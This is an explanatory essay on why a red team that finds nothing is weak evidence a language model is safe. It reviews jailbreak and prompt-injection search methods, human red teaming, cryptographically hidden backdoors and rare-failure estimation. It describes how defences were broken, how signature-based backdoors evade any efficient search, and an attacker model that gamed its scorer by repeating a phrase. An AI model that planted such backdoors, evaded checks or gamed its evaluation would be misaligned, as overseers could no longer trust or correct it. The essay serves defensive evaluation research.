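| 90% | 9% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

For a new defence, a 50% starting probability of failure is probably too low. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues substantially weakened all thirteen image defences they attacked, and Nasr and colleagues did the same to all twelve language-model defences they attacked. Researchers may pick defences they expect to break, so the true share of breakable defences could be lower. But a tester who starts at 95% and finds nothing would need a search that detects more than 99.4% of failures to bring that probability below 10%.

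Almost any large chatbot will produce something harmful for somebody, so the probability that it has *some* failure is close to 1 before testing starts. The calculation is more useful for a narrower question, such as whether a skilled person could get the model's help with one particular request in a day.

### Twelve defences that had looked safe

Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences in October 2025, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI agent that reads the text carries them out.

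Nasr and colleagues drew on four kinds of search:

- The gradient attack was GCG.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an attack, sees the result and a score, and revises its attempt over five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions for each task, and training on the scores adjusts its weights. It also receives the methods section of the paper that describes the defence.
- In the evolutionary attack, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries to the target.
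- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The automated attacks reached success rates of 95% or more on seven defences and about 90% or more on three others, all filters that look for malicious text. The rate was 71% on a fourth filter, PIGuard. Against the remaining defence, Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

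The prompt-injection experiments include a direct check on null results. Nasr and colleagues tested four models, each without a defence and with each of seven defences, for 32 combinations. They attacked each combination with a fixed template, the kind of test many developers rely on, and with the evolutionary search. In 12 combinations, the template had a 0% success rate, while the search succeeded on 47% to 89% of tasks.

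Eight of the 12 involve GPT-5 Mini, on which the template never worked. With no added defence, the search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time, but a red team that used only the template would have reported no successful attacks. Successful searches on this model typically needed only 38 to 110 queries, depending on the defence.

A red team that doesn't know how a defence works may miss failures that a well-informed attacker would find. Against MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information.

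The study provides limited evidence about gradient attacks because Nasr and colleagues ran GCG on only one of the twelve defences, RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the model's prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Gradient search can evidently be good enough when a defence is weak, but this result is no evidence of how the two methods would compare on the other eleven.

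The results can't be used to rank the attacks or the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and the benchmarks and budgets differed. Some automated scores were also misleading. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to rule out such exploits of the scoring. Despite these limitations, the results show that the original evaluations missed failures that were fairly easy to find.

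### Several searches with the same blind spot

Running more searches helps more when they miss different failures, so two different searches could easily be more informative than ten near-copies of one. Suppose two searches each miss 30% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they miss exactly the same failures, the pair still misses 30%. For a red team that initially put the chance of a failure at 50%, finding nothing with both searches lowers that chance to 8% in the first case and 23% in the second.

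Success rates alone don't show how much two attacks overlap. Xu and colleagues point out in their survey of jailbreaks that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, two of which use gradients, and give enough detail to estimate their overlap. They tested the attacks on 240 HarmBench requests against versions of Llama-3-8B with three different defences. RR comes from the work that introduced Circuit Breakers, LAT is latent adversarial training, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. The table gives success rates in percent. The second column is calculated from the six separate rates, assuming the attacks' misses were independent.

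| | Best single attack | All six, if independent | All six, measured | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 12 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 12 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 86 | 68.3 | 87.9 |

If the six attacks had missed independently on DERTA, about 14% of the requests would have survived all of them, but 32% did. Part of the reason must be that some requests are harder than others for every attack. Whatever the reasons, a request that has survived five attacks is more likely than average to survive the sixth.

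Gautam and colleagues varied the kind of search while keeping its length fixed. An AI coding agent spent 30 cycles improving a program that attacks GPT-4.1, always starting from the same nine techniques. When the agent could change only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique, the attacks had an average success rate of 46% over the final 13 cycles. The average was 64% when it could also add new techniques described in words, and 79% when it could rewrite any part of the program.

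When the agent could change only settings, success soon stopped rising. The moves available to it set that limit, but a tester watching the run could reasonably have thought that the search had found most of the failures and that further cycles would be a waste. A search that has levelled off is therefore weak evidence that few failures remain.

### People against automated attacks

Human attackers may be the best way to add variety. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the evolutionary search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both had attacked. The search succeeded on 20 (69%), while at least one person succeeded on every scenario.

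But that compares many people with a single run of a program. As with Best-of-N, many tries can make success likely even if each one has only a small chance. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The search also ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues say its results vary a good deal between runs. Several independent runs might close much of the gap, but extending a single run probably would not, because most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

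Li and colleagues found a wider gap. They hired experienced red teamers to attack the models through an ordinary chat interface, with 30 minutes per attempt and up to three people trying each request. As the table shows, the red teamers succeeded on between 52% and 88% of the requests on the three models, well above all six automated attacks combined. They also succeeded on 70% of the requests on a fourth, commercial model, CYGNET, whose developers had reported 0% for automated attacks of this kind. The developers may have used different instructions for the model, so those two figures aren't strictly comparable.

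It isn't clear how much of this was human skill. The red teamers could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had to succeed with one message, and about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. The automated attacks may therefore have failed because they searched badly or because they searched only single messages. To find out which, researchers would have to limit people to one message or let the automated attacks hold conversations too. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as proof that people are better.

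The requests that people broke are known failures, so the share of them that the automated attacks also broke gives a rough detection rate. On LAT, people broke 75.4% of the requests and the six attacks together broke 10.0%. The attacks therefore found at most 13% of the known failures, even if people also broke every request that the attacks did. The same calculation gives at most 16% for RR and 78% for DERTA. A null result from the six attacks on a request would have meant very little on LAT but might have meant quite a lot on DERTA. The attacks and their settings were the same on both, so a detection rate measured on one model may not hold for another.

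Human red teamers can also find fewer failures than a good automated attack. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 100% of its requests against Circuit Breakers, compared with 52% for Li and colleagues' human red teamers. The set-ups differ, and the automated attack had far more attempts than a person can make in half an hour. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a null result from human red teamers as conclusive.

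The red teamers' expertise also matters. In a separate experiment, they tried to recover biological knowledge that Li and colleagues had trained a model to forget. Most had no technical background in biology and found 30 minutes too short, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit. The team did better than the automated attacks but succeeded less often than against any of the four defences, and biology specialists might have recovered more.

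### Does a failure matter if nobody can find it?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, as security researchers usually do. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster does not offer the kind of security that a good cipher does.

A reader could fairly object that most attackers don't have a computing cluster, let alone the model's weights, and that a failure nobody finds does no harm. Some failures also matter much more than others. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broadly they apply and how easy they are to use. On that scale, an unreliable jailbreak that gets a chatbot to tell a rude joke would rank far below a reliable one that gets help with a weapon.

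Another approach is to estimate how much money an attack would take. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, but the testing did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of null result is more useful because the same testing succeeded against the other two models, which shows that it could find failures.

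However, attacks become cheaper to find. Gautam and colleagues produced two sets of 200 attack prompts for $116 in about 15 hours of runs, without graphics processors or human labels. AI agents in *Claudini* have already written better attack algorithms than the published ones. Once someone has paid to find a jailbreak, others may be able to copy it for almost nothing.

Limiting attackers' access protects a model less than it might seem. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, red teamers with only a chat window got the model to comply with far more harmful requests than GCG and AutoPrompt did, even though those two methods could use the model's weights.

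The number of attackers also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests and red-teaming competitions, lists 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 achieved at least one break and about three in four found nothing. A company that hired one of them at random would probably have seen no breaks, even though the group recorded 157,308.

The objection is a good reason to make a narrower claim, but that claim still needs evidence. A red team may be able to conclude that attackers with a certain level of access, skill and money are unlikely to find a certain kind of failure, but only if it shows that its own search was at least as good as theirs would be. A competent red team can probably show this for an amateur with an afternoon to spare, but it is much harder to show for thousands of people with months to work after release.

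### Searches in recent safety reports

Reports released with new models vary in how much they support such a claim. The robustness chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. The multi-turn tests improve on the single-message tests that Li and colleagues criticised. A null result from the static tests, which reuse a fixed collection of attacks, is the weakest evidence of the three, because Nasr and colleagues' fixed template often found nothing where a search succeeded.

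In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index combines this test with four public evaluations and measures whether models still answer harmless questions. This last measure makes it useful for comparing models, since one that refused everything would look perfectly robust in a test of refusals alone. A high score means that a model resists familiar techniques, but a determined attacker might still succeed.

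SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is more specific about what its testers had access to and when. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, received the model on October 26 and updated versions on November 6. It delivered its final report on November 13, after about 18 days in total and one week with the launch candidates. One benchmark tested whether the model would refuse to help someone evade biological screening, and every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

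SecureBio also tested the model without the separate classifiers that OpenAI places around it. An early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. If SecureBio had tested only the complete system, it would have missed that one of the two layers of protection was hardly working. A null result on a layered system may mean that every layer works, or that only one does and an attacker has only that layer to get past.

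The full system's refusals are also specific to that benchmark. Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra with single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with biological weapons, and reports a 2.9% chance of a break within one attempt. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ and the safeguards may have differed too. But Gray Swan did find breaks, and an attacker who can try many times has a better chance than 2.9%.

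## Failures that no affordable input search can find

Better searches have found many failures that weaker ones missed. GCG broke models that AutoPrompt could not, and IHO broke models that GCG could not. But a red team that finds nothing cannot always settle whether a model has failures by improving its search, because some failing inputs are easy to recognise but would take too much computation for anyone to find.

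### A trigger made of prime factors

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a model whose failures are impractical to find by searching over inputs. Suppose the model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but a tester has to factor the number to trigger the failure. If the number has two prime factors of equal length, there are about $10^{305}$ primes of the right size.

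Feedback from near misses doesn't help. For example, the much smaller number 8,051 is 83 × 97. A search that tries to bring the product closer to 8,051 would rank 2 × 4,025, which misses by 1, above 83 × 96, which misses by 83, even though 83 and 96 are much closer to the correct factors. If the model's behaviour depends only on whether the check passes, every wrong guess has the same loss, so the search gets even less information.

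A tester who understood the model's weights might see the check and know that the failure exists, yet be unable to trigger it. The failure could still happen after release, for instance if somebody published the factors.

### Planting a backdoor with a digital signature

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can build such failures into a classifier. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then charges applicants to tell them which small details of an application to change so that the model approves it.

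The construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the secret key is infeasible. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The trainer takes any classifier and generates a pair of keys.
2. The trainer treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some entries, as space for a signature.
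3. A small added network uses the public key to check whether the signature fits the message.
4. If it does, the added network overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the original answer stands.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can invert. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.) Cryptographers generally believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

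Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, even with access to all the weights. This limits both gradient attacks and black-box searches, because any search that reliably and efficiently found such an input could also be used to forge signatures. If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, the backdoored one would have one close to every input, and no efficient search without the key could find any of them.

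Exact verification has the same limit, because a complete verifier would have to either forge a signature or run for an impractically long time. An incomplete verifier would at least not certify the model, since it cannot prove a false statement.

Someone reading the weights might still notice the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also give constructions in which the weights reveal nothing. One applies to a network with a single hidden layer, whose units compute cos(2π(g·x + b)) with random weights g. The trainer uses the normal algorithm and data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every unit changes sign and the classifier's answer flips. Telling these weights from normally drawn ones would require an efficient solution to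 lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

However, hiding the tampering does not necessarily hide the failures. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples for this network that are stronger than the ones the secret key provides. A red team could therefore break the network without learning that it had a backdoor. The signature construction does guarantee that an efficient search won't find the backdoor's failures, although its tampering is easier to spot.

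### What this says about honestly trained models

The theorem shows that such failures can exist, but the trainer in the proof adds a signature check on purpose, and nothing in the proof suggests that training on ordinary data would produce one by accident. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for a typical null result. For example, GCG found no failures in the model with Circuit Breakers, but IHO soon found some with a practical amount of compute.

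A hidden backdoor is also useless to an attacker without the key. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that trained its own model and worries about outsiders, but not for a company that bought its model, because the seller could have planted a backdoor and kept the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues come closer to a result about honest training. Their networks take whole-number inputs and begin with a fixed random layer that compresses them, followed by layers that can't stretch or shrink distances much. A dishonest trainer can give such a network a backdoor that makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. The honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart.

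Their proof also implies that honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs of inputs and that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find them. So a failure can be impossible to find efficiently even if nobody planted it. But language models don't normally begin with a fixed random layer, and two inputs producing nearly the same output is a very different failure from a harmful reply.

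*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language models that built cryptographic modules into a transformer's weights. No efficient adversary can trigger the resulting backdoors, even with access to the weights, but the construction does not fully hide the tampering.

A buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, which cancels any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. A trainer who expects this can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise to cancel those makes the classifier less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that further training can fail to remove a backdoor, because a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent does not change it.

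### Describing an input instead of producing it

Developers often try to remove failures by adversarial training, which requires producing the failing inputs. The factoring example shows how this can fail. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay that develops a proposal by Christiano, adds the more ordinary case of future situations that nobody can predict in full detail.

Christiano proposed letting the adversary supply a description of the input, such as "contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". An overseer, perhaps a more capable version of the model, then judges whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits the description. If so, training penalises the model, even though nobody has factored RSA-2048.

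This moves the difficulty to the overseer, who must predict how the model would behave on an input that nobody can run. That would take a much better understanding of how models work internally. The adversary could also describe something impossible, such as an even prime factor of RSA-2048, which is odd. Penalising the model for what it would do in that case might make it worse without preventing any real failure.

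### Estimating the rate of a failure nobody has found

A tester who cannot find a failure may still be able to estimate how often it occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token, using eight random distributions of input text, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code.

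To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually never produce a given one of these tokens.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, where the failure is more common, and corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, then

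$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[x \text{ fails}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right].$$

Suppose a single failing input has a probability of one in a million under p and one in ten under q. A thousand draws from q would produce about 100 failures. Each is weighted by $p/q = 10^{-5}$, so the average over all draws is about $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1000 = 10^{-6}$, which matches the input's probability under p.

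The hard part of importance sampling is finding a good proposal distribution q, which is itself an attack search. One version uses average gradients to decide which tokens to make more common at each position. Another takes a random walk through complete inputs, proposing each step with a token swap adapted from GCG. If the search finds no failing input, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero, even if failing inputs exist.

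*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need a failing input. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's internal activations just before it chooses a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token.

The weakness is that uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. Suppose the two parts are single numbers, and real inputs produce only the pairs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), each equally often. The two numbers are uncorrelated. If the model outputs the target token only when their sum exceeds 3, no real input produces that token. But recombining the parts gives (2, 2) one time in sixteen, so the method would estimate a rate of about 6%.

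The table shows the factor by which each method's estimates were typically off, calculated from the mean squared errors in the logarithms, which Wu and Hilton report. A value of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
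| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did better at every size. But these figures make all the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates to fit the known probabilities of other tokens, which a tester with a real model would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark without this adjustment. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation instead overestimated the probability, and did so most where the true probability was smallest.

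Their own method also works on activations, but uses a series of thresholds that get closer to the failure. If a tenth of the activations pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on for eight thresholds, the estimated probability is $10^{-8}$. This method reduced the bias, but its errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates.

Which method is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than the older extrapolation on two models and about as well on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety tester might well prefer.

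Estimation can in principle succeed where every input search fails. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives its probability, about one in $10^{77}$. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's account of the same research, presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it seems to be in training.

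### Forecasting failures from near misses

Another approach uses the randomness of a chatbot's replies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that each got only refusals may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest values can show how close the model is to failing.

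Jones and colleagues draw on extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs. They found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. For example, if the highest probability is $10^{-8}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000, the exponent has halved with ten times as many queries. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be $10^{-2}$ among 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ among 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

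They tested this on Claude models from 2024, with queries about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the values. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

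Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so relying on a single forecast is risky. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other harmful replies. A smaller test accepted any reply containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether some query would produce such a reply more than half the time.

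Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, a true rate of one in a million will look about a hundred times too high.

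### Why a rate is not a worst case

Unlike a failure rate, a model's worst case doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, only on which inputs are allowed. If a tester draws 20-token suffixes at random from Llama-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{90}$ possibilities, so a single failing suffix adds only about $10^{-90}$ to the failure rate, even though an attacker who knows it can use it every time. To rule out such a suffix, the tester would have to show that the failure rate is below about $10^{-90}$. For comparison, the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark have probabilities of about $10^{-9}$.

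More generally, if no input is more than K times as likely in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most K times the test rate. K may be modest when a product gains new users, but it is $10^{90}$ for the attacker with one suffix. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

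Even rewording that isn't meant as an attack can make a harmful reply much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the small model Phi-4, the most effective rewrite raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models give extremely long replies, and how often the ten open models among them get stuck repeating themselves. The estimates varied substantially with the method of generating random prompts. The paper presents the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often these behaviours occur in real use.

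Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. This would cover the attacker's input in principle, but it could make the failure rate far too small to estimate with current methods. A signature backdoor is an extreme case because random inputs would almost never trigger it. An estimate close to zero would be correct, even though someone with the key could make the model fail every time.

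A failure rate is more useful than a worst case for some decisions. Jones and colleagues point out that an attack search may find failures too rare to occur in practice. A developer worried about ordinary users triggering failures by accident would rather know how many failures to expect than whether some unreadable string could cause one.

### Searching inside the model

A tester can also search for failures by changing the model's activations instead of its input. In the factoring example, some internal value might change from 0 to 1 when the check passes. An attack that sets this value to 1 directly would reveal the bad behaviour without factoring anything.

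Gradient attacks work on activations and embeddings much as they do on pixels, and latent adversarial training relies on this. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) cites the difficulty of using gradients on tokens as a reason to work on embeddings.

The attack can also reach internal states that no input produces. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two units, a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0), and fail if both units exceed 0.3. No input can cause this, because at least one unit is always zero. But at x = 0.4, where a is 0.4 and b is 0, an attack that raises b by 0.4 makes the network fail.

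In both the factoring model and the two-unit network, searching the inputs finds no failure, but changing an internal value causes one. Only the factoring model has a real input that triggers its failure. Limiting the attack to small internal changes doesn't reliably separate the two cases, because a unit's scale is weak evidence of which values real inputs can produce.

Published results appear to include both correct warnings and false alarms. The image attacks that always succeeded against a model built on Vicuna were probably a correct warning, since GCG later found text that worked on a similar task. But attacks on activations control far more of a model's output than attacks on tokens do, and much of that extra control may have no equivalent in text.

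An older paper, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019), found that image classifiers trained to resist changes to their inputs were still highly vulnerable to small changes in their inner layers. This result is harder to interpret, because either PGD had missed failures at the input or many of the internal failures were unreachable from the input. Training against the internal attacks improved accuracy under PGD on the input, so at least some of the weaknesses they exposed seem relevant to real images.

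Resisting internal attacks doesn't guarantee safety either, since IHO still jailbroke a chatbot with latent adversarial training on more than half of the behaviours.

The rare-token benchmark cannot show how common false alarms are, because every target token had appeared in the 4.3 billion random samples. An overestimate there means the estimated rate was too high for an event that does occur. Measuring false alarms would require targets that no input can produce. This could be done on small networks, where a complete verifier could check whether any allowed input causes each failure found in the activations.
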